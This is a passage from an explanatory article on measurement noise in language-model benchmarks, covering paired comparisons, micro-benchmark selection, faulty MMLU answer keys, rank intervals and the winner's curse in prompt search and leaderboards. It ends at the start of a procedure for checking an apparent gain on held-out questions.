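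Wang shows that a training curve can still be a fair guide if answer noise is much larger than question noise in the paired comparison. This is most likely when the two models are closely related. In Wang's example, two training runs from the same checkpoint were tested on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified, and one scored higher at every step. An unpaired analysis showed no meaningful difference, but a paired one gave a z-score of 1.7, just below the usual threshold of 1.96. Averaging the results on each problem over five consecutive checkpoints raised the z-score to 3.5, strong evidence of a real difference.

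The size of that increase makes sense because question noise in this comparison was only about one sixth of answer noise. If answer noise is 1 unit, the total standard error for a single checkpoint is √(1 + 1/36), or 1.01 units. Averaging five checkpoints divides the answer variance by five but doesn't change the question variance, so the standard error falls to √(1/5 + 1/36), or 0.48 units. The z-score should therefore roughly double, from 1.7 to about 3.6.

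Averaging 36 answers per question would reduce the answer noise to the size of the question noise. Beyond that, a smoother curve would mostly give a false impression of precision.

Researchers can check whether the condition holds if they have several answers per question from both models. They average each model's answers, take the difference on each question and calculate the variance of these differences. With K answers per question, some answer noise remains in the averages and has to be subtracted:

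question variance = variance of the averaged differences − answer variance/K

Wang found that, with five answers per question, omitting this correction made the estimate of question variance wrong by about 70%, even with 2,000 resampled questions.

The check is especially important for MMLU because, with the usual scoring method, reruns of the same checkpoint show almost no answer noise. Differences between nearby checkpoints or prompt versions are more informative, but a curve drawn from them is a fair guide only if that variation is larger than the question noise.

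## Experiments that replace a benchmark with a smaller sample of it

Researchers can measure question noise directly by treating the results of a large benchmark as the truth, drawing a small set of questions from it, and checking whether the small set ranks two models in the same order as the full benchmark does. They usually do this to save money, but the results also show how far to trust a comparison based on 100 questions.

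### How often a small set ranks two models correctly

Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, compared several ways of choosing such a set, which they call a micro-benchmark. They used published question-by-question results from hundreds of open models on four benchmarks, including MMLU and MMLU-Pro. In each trial, they randomly picked 300 source models, whose results guided the choice of questions, and 50 target models to rank with the micro-benchmark. They also set aside half of the questions for a later check.

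They then grouped the pairs of target models by the gap between their full scores, in steps of half a point. The smallest gap at which the micro-benchmark ranks at least 80% of pairs correctly is its Minimum Detectable Ability Difference (MDAD). These are the results for MMLU-Pro after 100 trials, with 95% margins:

| Method of choosing questions | MDAD, 50 questions | MDAD, 100 questions |
|---|---|---|
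| Random sampling | 6.6 points (±0.9) | 4.4 points (±0.6) |
| tinyBenchmarks | 5.2 points (±0.8) | 3.7 points (±0.6) |
| Anchor Points | 4.1 points (±1.2) | 3.7 points (±0.9) |

The theory of question noise predicts the figures for random sampling very well. Under Wang's rule, two models that score near 35%, the middle of the range on MMLU-Pro, should give different results on about 23% of questions, which makes the paired standard error 4.8 points on 100 questions. The better model comes out ahead 80% of the time if its true lead is 0.84 standard errors, or 4.0 points. Counting ties as failures adds about half a question to the lead required. The predicted lead is therefore 4.5 points for 100 questions and 6.7 for 50.

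The same calculation applies to the engineer's chemistry test. Suppose a modification changes 10% of answers and raises true accuracy by one percentage point. On a random set of 100 questions, the modified version would score higher about 56% of the time, tie 12% of the time and score lower 32% of the time. The engineer would need about 800 questions for it to score higher 80% of the time.

Even 80% is a lenient standard, since it allows one wrong or tied verdict in five. The MDAD also refers to the gap on the full benchmark, and someone who has run only the small set doesn't know that gap. A 4.4-point lead for one model on 100 random questions is only 0.9 standard errors, with a p-value of about 0.36.

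### How Anchor Points and tinyBenchmarks choose questions

Both methods select questions that can stand in for many others. If the same models tend to fail the same forty questions, one of them may be enough to represent all forty.

Anchor Points starts with the probability that each source model gives to the right answer on every question. It treats two questions as similar if the models that do well on one also do well on the other. K-medoids clustering then divides the questions into groups and picks a central question from each. A new model answers only the central questions. Its estimated score is the average probability it gives to the right answers, weighted by the size of each question's group.

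tinyBenchmarks uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the abilities of the test takers and the demands of the questions together. From the source models' results, it gives each question a list of numbers (ten in this experiment) that describe those demands. It groups questions with similar numbers and picks the one nearest the centre of each group.

These methods help most when the sample is very small. With ten MMLU questions, tinyBenchmarks had an MDAD of 12.5 points, compared with 20 for random sampling. On MMLU-Pro, Anchor Points could rank models about 4 points apart with ten questions, and adding another 90 barely improved the result. Yauney and colleagues suspect it does well because it selects questions by how the source models' results vary together, which is closely related to ranking. It also uses probabilities instead of right-or-wrong marks,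 which probably removes some noise.

Once samples reached about 250 questions, random sampling was competitive with both methods. With 1,000 questions, Anchor Points was the worst method tested, perhaps because its groups were very uneven in size. On MMLU-Pro, 47% of the groups contained a single question, while the largest tenth of the groups contained half of all questions. So 100 of the 1,000 chosen questions carried half the weight in the estimated score. If every chosen question were equally noisy, the estimate would be no more precise than one from about 360 equally weighted questions.

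Models of the same size are harder to rank because their scores are closer together. In a group of 32 instruction-tuned models with 8 billion parameters, every method had an MDAD of at least 5 points with 25 questions, and 51% of the pairs were no more than 5 points apart. Even with 1,000 questions, most methods had an MDAD of 2 points, and 21% of the pairs were no more than 2 points apart. The scores of forty modified versions of one model would probably be even closer together.

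### Why a small average error can still give the wrong order

Developers of small benchmarks often report the average error between estimated and full scores. Even a seemingly small average error of 2 points is twice as large as a one-point difference between two models.

If the errors follow a bell curve, an average absolute error of 2 points corresponds to a standard deviation of 2.5 points. For two models with independent errors, the error in the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 3.5 points. A model with a true lead of 1 point would then score higher only 61% of the time, and it would need a true lead of 3 points to score higher 80% of the time.

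Errors that the models share don't affect their order. With a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, the lead needed falls from 3 points to 2.1. This is how Anchor Points could rank models better than random sampling on 100 MMLU-Pro questions, even though its average error was larger.

Yauney and colleagues also tested BenTo, a method that selects whole subjects. It chose three MMLU subjects with 801 questions in total. Its average error was 1.34 points and its MDAD was 1.5, almost the same as for 801 random questions (1.30 and 1.5). If errors of that size were independent across models, the MDAD would be about 1.9, so the models probably shared some of their errors.

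### When fewer questions give a better answer

A subset of a benchmark can predict some things better than the full benchmark, such as how larger models trained on different datasets will rank, although it can't better reproduce the full benchmark's own ranking. To test this, Heineman and colleagues ordered the 57 MMLU subjects by signal-to-noise ratio (the spread between models divided by the noise between checkpoints) and added them one at a time, starting with the highest. The best 16 subjects gave a decision accuracy 2.6 points higher than all 57. For AutoBencher, a benchmark written by a language model, six topics gave a decision accuracy 5 points higher than the full set.

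Adding questions can make a difference between two models harder to detect if the models score about the same on the added questions. Suppose a modification adds one point on a set of 5,000 questions and changes 10% of the answers. The paired standard error is 0.45 points, so the gain is 2.2 standard errors. If we add 5,000 questions on which the modification also changes 10% of the answers but leaves the score the same, the gain halves to 0.5 points. The standard error falls only to 0.32 points, so the gain is then 1.6 standard errors.

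Adding questions also can't remove noise that affects many answers together. When Heineman and colleagues drew random subsets of several benchmarks, all the benchmarks improved as the subsets grew to about 1,000 questions, but some gained little after that. A 1,000-question subset of ARC Easy, a school science test, had higher decision accuracy than the whole of MMLU. AutoBencher had the most checkpoint-to-checkpoint noise of the benchmarks compared, despite having more than 30,000 questions.

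The 2.6-point gain for the 16 subjects may be partly luck, since it amounts to only about eight more of the 300 pairs of datasets in the right order. The signal comes from small models trained on the 25 datasets, and decision accuracy then tests how well small models rank those same datasets. There were also 57 possible stopping points when adding subjects, so choosing 16 after seeing the results would favour a number that did well by chance.

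How much this matters depends on how many pairs changed. Suppose the 16 subjects and the full test disagreed on 20 pairs, with the 16 subjects right on 14 and wrong on 6. The sign test gives a p-value of 0.12, which is too low because each dataset appears in 24 pairs, so the pairs aren't independent. If the different stopping points amounted to about five independent tries, selection alone would produce an average gain of about 1.7 points. If only eight pairs changed and all improved, the evidence would be much stronger.

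Some of the gain is probably real, because the signal-to-noise ratio doesn't use the large models' results, so ranking subjects by it does not directly select for decision accuracy. The AutoBencher result also suggests that some of the gain is real. A cleaner test would choose the subjects using about half of the datasets and measure decision accuracy on the rest. The 13 remaining datasets would form only 78 pairs, and a difference of 2.6 points would be just two pairs, so researchers would have to repeat the split many times.

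Yauney and colleagues ran a similar check on questions instead of datasets, using the half they had set aside. Micro-benchmarks chosen from a whole benchmark ranked models almost as well on the unused half, except on the small GPQA benchmark. When they chose a separate set for each MMLU-Pro subject, the MDAD rose by an average of 1.07 points for tinyBenchmarks and 0.37 for Anchor Points. It also rose by 1.18 points for random sampling, which can't overfit, so the increase seems to come mostly from ordinary differences between samples of questions. This result is less reassuring for a choice based on 25 datasets than for methods that learn from 300 source models.

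### Wrong answer keys

Some subjects may separate models poorly because their questions are faulty. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts check 100 questions from each of the 57 subjects. The experts looked for unclear questions, unclear options, wrong answer keys, and questions with no right answer or more than one. The 5,700 questions, labelled by type of error, make up MMLU-Redux.

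| Subjects | Questions with errors |
|---|---|
| Virology | 57% |
| Logical fallacies, college chemistry | Over 20% |
| Professional law, business ethics, formal logic, human aging, global facts, machine learning, miscellaneous, public relations | Over 10% |
| All of MMLU (estimate) | 6.49% |

About a third of the virology questions had the wrong answer marked as correct. In college chemistry, many errors came from copying. When a question ran over several lines, part of it sometimes became option A, and the real option D disappeared. So more than 20 of the 100 questions in the engineer's test are faulty.

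A wrong key is a systematic error. It penalises the right answer on every run, and adding more questions with the same share of wrong keys doesn't help. Confidence intervals don't allow for it either. If a share e of the questions is faulty, the measured difference between two models is:

measured gap = (1 − e) × gap on sound questions + e × gap on faulty questions

If 57% of the questions are faulty, a 7-point lead on the sound questions shrinks to 3 points overall when the two models do equally well on the faulty ones. The lead shrinks further if the better model more often loses points for right answers because the answer key is wrong. Faulty questions can also add noise. If no option is right, a model may give two options nearly equal probability, and a small modification can easily switch its choice.

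This suggests that subjects with many errors should have low signal-to-noise ratios, and Heineman and colleagues found some evidence for it. Of the 20 subjects with errors in at least 5% of questions, 10 were also among the 20 with the lowest ratios. But two unrelated lists of 20 subjects out of 57 would share seven on average, and ten or more about 7.5% of the time. The overlap is therefore weak evidence, and identifying subjects with many errors still requires checking the questions.

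Gema and colleagues also report that removing faulty questions changes model rankings. In virology, Llama 3.1 405B ranked 16th on the full set and first on the sound questions, but the second ranking covers only ten models, four of which tied for first. There were 43 sound questions, so the ten models' scores of 86% to 93% mean 37 to 40 right answers. Removing the faulty questions corrects a real bias, but it leaves so few questions that the new order is mostly noise.

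In professional law and formal logic, models did at least as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones. Gema and colleagues suggest that the models may have memorised the answer key. That is possible, but models can also give the expected answer to some faulty questions without having memorised it. For example, a law question that doesn't specify US law is unclear, but a model that assumes US law can still answer as expected.

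### How many models a subject can separate

A rank interval is the range of places a model could hold once chance is taken into account. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) calculates these intervals for 15 models on all 57 MMLU subjects, using existing results for 100 versions of the prompt. Averaging each model's results on each question over the 100 prompts removes most of the noise from the choice of prompt.

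Within each subject, they compared every pair of models question by question with a paired t-test, which divides the average difference by its standard error. Each model was compared with 14 others, so they applied Holm's correction, a slightly more lenient version of Bonferroni. The smallest of the 14 p-values has to be at most 0.025/14, the next at most 0.025/13 and so on, stopping at the first failure. They did this once to find which models were better and once to find which were worse. If three models are significantly better than a given model and five are significantly worse, it ranks between 4th and 10th.

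In abstract algebra, the intervals of all 15 models overlapped almost completely, so the test could not distinguish any of them, but in high school macroeconomics the models fell into several distinct groups.

Macroeconomics has more questions, but size is not the only reason some subjects separate models better than others. In *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026), Neuhof and Benjamini used 100 random questions from every subject. Clinical knowledge still separated the models into groups, while virology, the subject with the most faulty questions, hardly separated them. In 27 of the 57 subjects, at least 14 of the 15 models could have been in the top three.

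The researchers removed those 27 subjects and ranked the models again on the other 30. Choosing subjects by their results would normally make the final confidence intervals too narrow. To prevent this, they allotted 30% of the permitted error rate to choosing subjects and 70% to the final ranking. Selecting subjects by signal-to-noise ratio needs a similar safeguard if the same data are then used to test for a difference.

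The same study shows that the certainty of the overall ranking depends on what is treated as the sample. Treating every combination of question and prompt as a separate observation gives 570,000 observations and separates the 15 models clearly. Treating the 57 subjects as a sample of possible subjects makes several models' intervals overlap, and any of three models could be fourth. Treating the prompts as the sample gives a clear order again, even with only 57 prompts. Differences between subjects therefore add more uncertainty to the ranking of these models than differences between prompts do.

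In the earlier study, Neuhof and Benjamini also tested whether results on some subjects predict a model's rank on others. They set aside ten random subjects and used the other 47 to build a prediction interval for each model. Each model had a rank interval for each of the 47 subjects. The prediction interval runs from the 12th smallest of the lower ends to the 36th smallest of the upper ends. If new subjects resemble the old ones, it should contain the model's true rank in a new subject at least 45% of the time.

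On the ten held-out subjects, the intervals met that target for all 15 models. But a 45% guarantee allows an interval to miss more than half the time. With 47 subjects, a 90% guarantee would require an interval that runs from the lowest end to the highest end found across all of them. A single subject like abstract algebra would stretch it across nearly all 15 places. So 47 subjects give only a rough idea of where a model will rank on the next one.

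### Borrowing information from other subjects

If a topic has very few questions, results on other topics can help to estimate a model's accuracy. Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024), in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, compared three ways to do this. The direct estimate is the model's score on the topic. The regression estimate predicts that score from the model's identity, its confidence in its answers and the topic's description, using patterns learned from all the topics. The third method, empirical Bayes, blends the two:

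estimate = w × direct score + (1 − w) × regression prediction, where w = A/(A + σ²)

Here σ² is the variance in the direct score due to the choice of questions, and A is the typical squared distance between a topic's true accuracy and the regression's prediction. The blend gives more weight to the direct score when the topic has many questions or the regression fits badly.

The regression reduces noise but adds bias. In the experiments, it predicted similar accuracy on every topic for a given model, so it mostly captured the model's general ability. It would therefore overestimate a model's accuracy on its weak subjects and underestimate it on its strong ones. These errors would be large for a model like Gemma 3 4B, whose best and worst MMLU subjects are about 60 points apart.

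A simple calculation shows when the trade is worthwhile. Suppose the true accuracies in different subjects typically differ from the regression's prediction by 15 points, and the model gets about half of the questions right. The typical errors are then:

| Questions in the topic | Direct score | Regression | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.8 points | 15 points | 10.9 points |
| 25 | 10.0 points | 15 points | 8.3 points |
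| 100 | 5.0 points | 15 points | 4.7 points |
| 1,534 | 1.3 points | 15 points | 1.3 points |

Fogliato and colleagues found a similar pattern when they drew small samples from large benchmarks 1,000 times and compared the estimates with the full scores. Regression tended to beat the direct score on topics with up to 15 sampled questions, while the direct score was generally better on topics with more. Across the multiple-choice benchmarks, the blend of the two had a mean squared error on average 30% lower than the direct score's and 20% lower than the regression's. Its confidence intervals were about 20% narrower, though some contained the true value less often than the intended 95%. The regression fitted MMLU poorly, so the blend stayed closer to the direct scores there.

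The method does little to correct the engineer's result. With 100 chemistry questions and the same 15-point figure, w is 0.9. If the regression predicts 60% for both versions, the scores of 50% and 55% become 51% and 55.5%, so the gain shrinks only from 5 points to 4.5. The earlier shrinkage calculation reduced the same gain to one point because it compared the noise with the much smaller real variation between modifications. A model's scores in other subjects help to estimate its level in chemistry, but they are little help in judging whether a particular modification improved it.

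## Studies that pick a winner and score it again on other questions

To find out how much of a winner's lead was luck, researchers can score every configuration on one set of questions (the selection set), pick the best, and score it again on different questions (the confirmation set). Luck in the selection doesn't inflate the second score, so on average the drop between the two scores equals the overstatement in the first.

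A single drop in score proves little, because the second score also depends on which questions were picked. Suppose the engineer's winning version, which scored 55 in chemistry, would get half of all such questions right. On another 100 questions, it would score 55 or more about 18% of the time and show no drop. Researchers therefore average the drop over many repetitions or many models.

Researchers can get the second set of questions in several ways. Hu and Tang kept 600 questions out of the search. Others split one benchmark into random halves, pick the winner on one half, rescore it on the other, and repeat with a new split. A study can also draw small selection sets from a large benchmark and treat each configuration's score on the whole benchmark as its true score.

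### The best of eight configurations

In a study from October 2026, Viakhirev and colleagues drew small selection sets in this way. They ran one 7-billion-parameter Qwen model in eight configurations, combining two temperatures (0 and 0.7), prompts with and without five worked examples, and answers with and without written reasoning. Each configuration answered every question in four sets: 4,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, 1,319 from GSM8K, 1,172 from ARC-Challenge and 500 from MATH-500. They then drew 64 questions at random, picked the configuration that scored highest on them, and repeated this 20,000 times.

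On MMLU-Pro, the winner's score averaged 3.1 points above the best configuration's true score. The winner was not always the best configuration, and its true score averaged 0.4 points below the best. Its score would therefore drop by an average of 3.5 points if it were rescored on the whole set. The table gives this drop for all four benchmarks, along with an upper limit the researchers proved. In the last two columns, the 64 questions are divided so that each configuration answers a different 8.

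| Benchmark | Drop, same 64 questions | Upper limit | Drop, 8 questions each | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 3.5 points | 14.9 points | 21.4 points | 31.8 points |
| GSM8K | 1.6 points | 10.9 points | 7.3 points | 23.3 points |
| ARC-Challenge | 2.2 points | 8.8 points | 8.5 points | 18.8 points |
| MATH-500 | 2.1 points | 13.4 points | 15.1 points | 28.6 points |

With shared questions, the winner's true score was within a point of the best available on all four benchmarks, even though its measured score was 1.6 to 3.5 points too high. A small test can therefore be good enough for choosing a configuration and still give a misleading estimate of its performance.

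The maximum score of 100% also limits the overstatement, as the ARC-Challenge result for separate questions shows. The eight configurations had true scores of 89.5% to 91.7%. With 8 questions each, at least one of them nearly always got all 8 right, so the winning score was nearly always 100%, only 8.3 points above the best true score. A bell-curve calculation that ignores the maximum predicted an excess of 13.1 points, but the real excess was 8.2. For the same reason, luck cannot add more than 3 points to the score of a model whose true accuracy in an MMLU subject is 97%.

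### An upper limit on the overstatement

The upper limits in the table come from this formula for the best of K scores:

average overstatement ≤ c × √(SE₁² + SE₂² + … + SE_K²)

The value of c is (K − 1)/K if no two configurations have negatively correlated errors, which is usual when they answer the same questions. It is √((K − 1)/(2K)) if the errors are independent, as they are when each configuration has its own questions. The formula does not assume that the errors follow a particular distribution. Some pattern of errors reaches each limit, so neither limit can be lowered without further assumptions. Viakhirev and colleagues checked all the proofs in the proof assistant Lean.

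On 64 MMLU-Pro questions, each configuration's score has a standard error of about 6.0 points. The square root in the formula is then √(8 × 6.0²), or 17.0 points. Multiplying it by 7/8 gives the limit of 14.9 points. The measured drop was less than a quarter of this limit.

Much of the gap comes from the shape of the errors. The limit holds even in an extreme case where a single configuration, picked at random, gets a large lucky bonus. Real scores add up small amounts of luck from many questions, so their errors are closer to a bell curve. The largest of eight independent bell-curve errors, each with a standard deviation of 6.0 points, would average about 8.5 points.

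The configurations also shared much of their error. The shared part doesn't raise the average maximum, but it is included in the standard errors used in the formula. The largest of the eight errors actually averaged 5.2 points. The measured drop was smaller, at 3.5 points, because the configurations differed in true accuracy and the one with the largest error didn't always win.

The limit is safe but too loose to help judge small gains. For the engineer's forty versions on 100 chemistry questions, it is about 31 points. It grows roughly with the square root of the number of configurations, while the overstatement from ordinary errors grows much more slowly.

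The wider study covered 448 combinations of task, number of candidates, number of questions and design (shared or separate questions), some with small classifiers instead of language models. Sharing the questions again gave a smaller overstatement in all 220 pairs of results that were precise enough to compare, typically by a factor of nearly five. One group of 16 classifiers contained a pair with negatively correlated errors, so the correlations need checking before anyone uses (K − 1)/K.

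### Tuned prompts on MMLU-Pro

Viakhirev and colleagues fixed their eight configurations in advance. A prompt search is closer to the engineer's situation, because it produces many candidates and developers report the best. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied such searches on the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro. They tuned prompts for eleven open-weight models with random search and with DSPy, a library that optimises prompts automatically. Each search had a budget of 0.5, 1.5, 3 or 6.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models process), giving 176 combinations of subject, search method, model and budget.

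Their proposed method, called SIREN, begins when the search has ended:

1. The prompts that the search kept become a fixed shortlist.
2. Every prompt on the shortlist answers a separate pool of questions that the search never used.
3. A random split divides this pool into a scoring half and a held-out half.
4. Each prompt gets a weight that rises with its accuracy on the scoring half.
5. The weighted average of the prompts' accuracies on the held-out half is the score for that split.
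6. Ten such splits give ten scores, and their average is the reported result.

To get a confidence interval, the researchers calculate how much each question contributed to the result, both directly through the held-out halves and indirectly through the weights. They then multiply these contributions by random numbers 2,000 times and measure how much the total varies.

The study compared SIREN with the naive best score, which is the highest score of any shortlisted prompt on the whole pool. The table shows how far the naive best exceeded a reference score on average. It also shows how often the naive best correctly indicated whether the tuned system was better or worse than the model's default prompt, taking the reference as the truth.

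| Subject and search method | Excess of the naive best | Naive best correct | SIREN correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, random search | 3.06 points | 21 of 44 | 42 of 44 |
| Mathematics, DSPy | 1.43 points | 33 of 44 | 43 of 44 |
| Law, random search | 1.90 points | 15 of 44 | 42 of 44 |
| Law, DSPy | 1.01 points | 40 of 44 | 40 of 44 |

Judged against the reference, the naive best was right in only 109 of 176 cases, compared with 167 for SIREN. The reference strongly favours SIREN, though, because it comes from SIREN's own weighting rule, applied to the same scores with 100,000 splits instead of ten. SIREN was therefore almost bound to come close to it.

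The weighting rule also favours better prompts only slightly. A prompt with accuracy s, between 0 and 1, gets a weight proportional to eˢ, so two prompts that score 25% and 35% on the scoring half get weights of 47.5% and 52.5%. The reference is therefore close to a plain average of the shortlist, and a good prompt would beat it even without luck. Zhang and colleagues chose a gradual rule because their intervals require one. In simulations with two nearly tied prompts, 95% intervals for a rule that picks the winner contained the true value as little as 89.8% of the time. With a gradual rule that favoured the better prompt more strongly than eˢ does, they contained it between 93.7% and 96.0% of the time.

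The reference can be misleading, as it was for Yi-1.5 on mathematics. The model scored 19.6% with its default prompt. After a DSPy search with 1.5 million tokens, the naive best was 21.4% and the reference was 19.3%, so the apparent gain counts as an error under this comparison. But when the researchers picked the best prompt on each scoring half and rescored it on the held-out half, the average score over the ten splits was 21.1%, so most of the gain remained on other questions.

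That rescored winner gives a better idea of the winner's curse in this study:

| Subject and search method | Naive best above the reference | Rescored winner above the reference | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, random search | 3.06 points | 2.25 points | 0.81 points |
| Mathematics, DSPy | 1.43 points | 0.67 points | 0.76 points |
| Law, random search | 1.90 points | 1.17 points | 0.73 points |
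| Law, DSPy | 1.01 points | 0.08 points | 0.93 points |

By this measure, luck added less than a point on average. The rest of the excess in the first column comes from comparing the best prompt with a nearly average one. These drops are probably a little too large, because picking a prompt using half of the questions sometimes selects a worse one than using all of them.

In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues compare each method's estimate with the expected score of whatever that method would deploy. The naive best score was 0.22 points too high on average, and SIREN's average absolute error was 0.24 points. Both methods were right about whether tuning beat the default in 165 of 176 cases. Splitting the questions in half once, picking the winner on one half and rescoring it on the other, did worse. Its average error was 1.28 points and it was right in 126 cases, partly because each half has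 fewer questions.

However, the 0.22-point figure is probably too low for new questions. The appendix treats each prompt's score on the existing pool as its true score, and the naive best comes from that same pool, so the calculation counts any luck a prompt had on the whole pool as ability. The average overstatement in these searches was therefore probably between 0.2 and 0.9 points.

The paper's clearest evidence of a winner's curse is a simulation in which every candidate had the same true accuracy of about 59.6%. With 500 questions, the best of 3 candidates scored 1.5 points too high on average, the best of 10 scored 3.1 points too high and the best of 50 scored 4.0 points too high. When the best of 50 candidates for one system was compared with the best of 3 for an equally good system on the same questions, the first scored higher 94% of the time. Testing more candidates can therefore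 make a developer's system look better even when it isn't.

### Correcting a leaderboard without new questions

Leaderboards create the same problem on a larger scale, because readers look first at the top entry out of many. In a November 2026 audit, Xu and colleagues estimated the overstatement on 14 leaderboards for software repair, customer service, instruction following and other tasks. Their method, RULER, needs only the existing results, arranged in a table with one row per task and one column per model.

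The method imitates the original selection. It draws m rows at random, with replacement, and ranks the models on those tasks. The winner's score in this sample is usually higher than the same model's score on the full benchmark, and the excess is a small example of the winner's curse. The method repeats this 5,000 times, averages the excess and scales it to the size of the full benchmark:

correction = √(m/N) × average of (winner's score in the sample − same model's score on all N tasks)

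Drawing whole rows gives all models the same tasks, which preserves the correlation between their errors. The factor √(m/N) adjusts for the extra noise in a smaller sample. Xu and colleagues set m = N^0.9, so with 500 tasks, m is 268 and the factor is 0.73. Repeating the calculation for second place, third place and so on gives a correction for every position.

The samples are smaller than the benchmark to handle near-ties. Two equally good models will usually score slightly differently on the full benchmark, and resampling at full size would treat that chance gap as real. In smaller samples, noise outweighs the gap, so the two models swap places more often, as they would on new tasks.

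The audit's main example is SWE-bench Verified, which had 173 entries on 500 tasks as of February 2026. Each entry combines a model with the agent software that runs it. Two entries tied for first at 79.2%, and the correction lowers both by 0.90 points, to 78.3%. They came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the samples, and the third-placed entry came first in 26.4%, so the data hardly distinguish the three.

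Xu and colleagues also group entries into tiers. Each entry has an interval that covers the middle 80% of its ranks in the samples, and entries share a tier if all their intervals have at least one rank in common. The leading tier contains 13 of the 173 entries, but would contain 29 if the intervals covered 99%. That count also depends on treating the tasks as independent. The 500 tasks come from only 12 software projects, and when the researchers let all the tasks from one project vary together, the leading tier shrank to four entries, while the correction for first place hardly changed.

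The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, by a median of 0.8 points (four tasks). Seven of the 13 increases were smaller than the estimated overstatement of 0.90 points. This comparison is rough because the previous record was probably overstated too, so part of the error cancels in the difference, and because the estimate comes from the 2026 leaderboard, which had more entries than earlier ones. An increase of more than 0.90 points isn't convincing either, because even if two entries gave different results on only 10% of the 500 tasks, a lead would have to be about 2.8 points to be significant in a paired comparison.

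Seven of the 14 leaderboards had a correction for first place above one point, and only two had a single entry in the leading tier.

| Leaderboard | Tasks | Models | Correction for first place | Models in leading tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench, instruction following | 50 | 81 | 3.86 points | 19 |
| Tau2-Bench, airline customer service | 50 | 7 | 3.07 points | 5 |
| Tau2-Bench, retail customer service | 114 | 7 | 2.20 points | 5 |
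| Tau2-Bench, telecom customer service | 114 | 7 | 0.18 points | 1 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (general instructions) | 805 | 208 | 0.54 points | 3 |
| WildBench (requests from real users) | 988 | 63 | 0.09 points | 2 |

The retail and telecom leaderboards have the same number of tasks and the same number of models, but the correction is twelve times larger for retail. The telecom leader scored 98.25% and came first in 94% of the samples, so luck contributed little to its win. On the retail leaderboard, five of the seven models had scores too close to tell apart.

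To test the correction, Xu and colleagues split each benchmark's tasks into random halves 200 times. They ranked the models and calculated the correction on one half, then rescored the winner on the other. Before correction, the winner's score fell by an average of 2.38 points across the 14 leaderboards. After correction, the average absolute error was 0.73 points. Because each split uses only half the tasks to rank the models and half to rescore the winner, the uncorrected drop is about 1.4 times what the full benchmark would give for closely matched models.

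The correction failed in some cases, even though it helped on average. On LiveBench instruction following, with 25 tasks in each half, the winner dropped by 7.8 points and the correction removed only 4.6 of them. On two leaderboards with a clear leader, Tau2-Bench telecom and the pooled LiveBench score, the correction was larger than the drop and made the error worse. It also overcorrected in a simulation with two models 10 points apart, subtracting 0.18 points when the true overstatement was less than 0.01. The correction works best when several models have similar scores, which is also when it matters most.

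Correcting the winner's score for average overstatement also doesn't make an individual score precise. In simulated versions of SWE-bench Verified, the correction reduced the average overstatement from 1.41 to 0.21 points, but the typical error fell only from 1.97 to 1.55 points. The remaining error is ordinary question noise, which only more tasks can reduce. The researchers estimate that SWE-bench Verified would need about 2,500 tasks to reduce the expected overstatement of the winner's score to half a point.

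RULER can correct only for selection among the entries on the leaderboard. If a developer privately tested ten equally good versions that differed on 10% of the tasks and submitted the best, its score would be about 1.5 points too high on average. That is more than RULER's correction for first place on SWE-bench Verified, and readers couldn't detect it from the public table. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that selective reporting, repeated submissions and leaked test questions can add further bias. They also treat each model's recorded answers as fixed, so the method doesn't account for answer noise.

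### When the drop is large and when it is negligible

All these studies allow the same measurement, which is the winner's score on the questions used to pick it minus its score on other questions:

| What the winner was picked from | Questions used to pick | Average drop |
|---|---|---|
| 8 configurations on MMLU-Pro, each with its own questions | 8 | 21.4 points |
| Self-improvement loops, greedy rule | 16, reused every round | 13 to 20 points |
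| 81 models on LiveBench instruction following | 25 | 7.8 points |
| 8 configurations on MMLU-Pro, same questions | 64 | 3.5 points |
| 173 entries on SWE-bench Verified | 250 | 2.0 points |
| Self-improvement loops, greedy rule | 256, reused every round | 1 to 5 points |
| 63 models on WildBench | 494 | 0.1 points |

The number of questions matters most, but it isn't the only factor. The loops had larger drops with 256 questions than WildBench had with 494, partly because they selected on the same questions for many rounds. WildBench also scores each answer on a scale instead of marking it right or wrong, which reduces noise.

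Hu and Tang tested the effect of a single round by splitting their 600 held-out questions 200 times. They picked the best rewrite of each round on one part and rescored it on the rest. When they used 16 questions to pick the winner, it kept 1% to 51% of its lead over the average rewrite, depending on the model and task. In theory, this share equals the reliability used for shrinkage, which is higher when the rewrites differ more in quality.

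If the 3.5-point drop for the best of eight configurations on 64 shared questions shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, it would be roughly 2.8 points on a 100-question MMLU subject and 0.24 points on the full test. The real drops would probably be smaller, because a larger test is also better at identifying the best configuration. Forty near-copies of one model, as in the engineer's search, would differ less in true accuracy than those eight configurations, so a larger share of the winner's lead would be luck. Near-copies also share more of their errors, which would reduce that share.

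None of these designs covers every source of luck. Viakhirev and colleagues' configurations did not depend on earlier results, whereas those in an automated search do. Zhang and colleagues studied the shortlist after the search had finished, which leaves open whether another search would find prompts of similar quality. In a separate check of one model on the law questions, they ran ten searches using five samples of training questions. The estimated gap between SIREN's target for one search and the average result of the ten was half a point, but its 95% interval ran from −3.0 to +1.9 points. Hu and Tang included the whole search, but many of their runs began with a one-sentence instruction that was easy to improve.

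All the studies also rescore the winner on questions from the same benchmark. If a prompt wins because it suits the layout of the questions, or a model wins because it has memorised faulty answer keys, the advantage carries over to the second set, so the drop between the two scores does not reveal it. In *Training-Free Looped Transformers*, the gains of two configurations on 16 tasks reversed on the full MMLU. Rescoring both on new questions from the same 16 tasks would have helped to separate the effect of luck from that of differences between the tests.

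## How to check an apparent gain on larger held-out data

The engineer has to decide whether to adopt the one winner, the version that scored 55 in chemistry when the original scored 50. This takes a single test on questions the search never used, with enough of them to detect a gain worth having. The engineer has to set the test's rules before seeing any results.

### The procedure

1. State the claim, including which questions it covers, which average it uses and the smallest gain that would matter. "This version gets more of MMLU's questions right" is testable, but "this version is better" is too vague.
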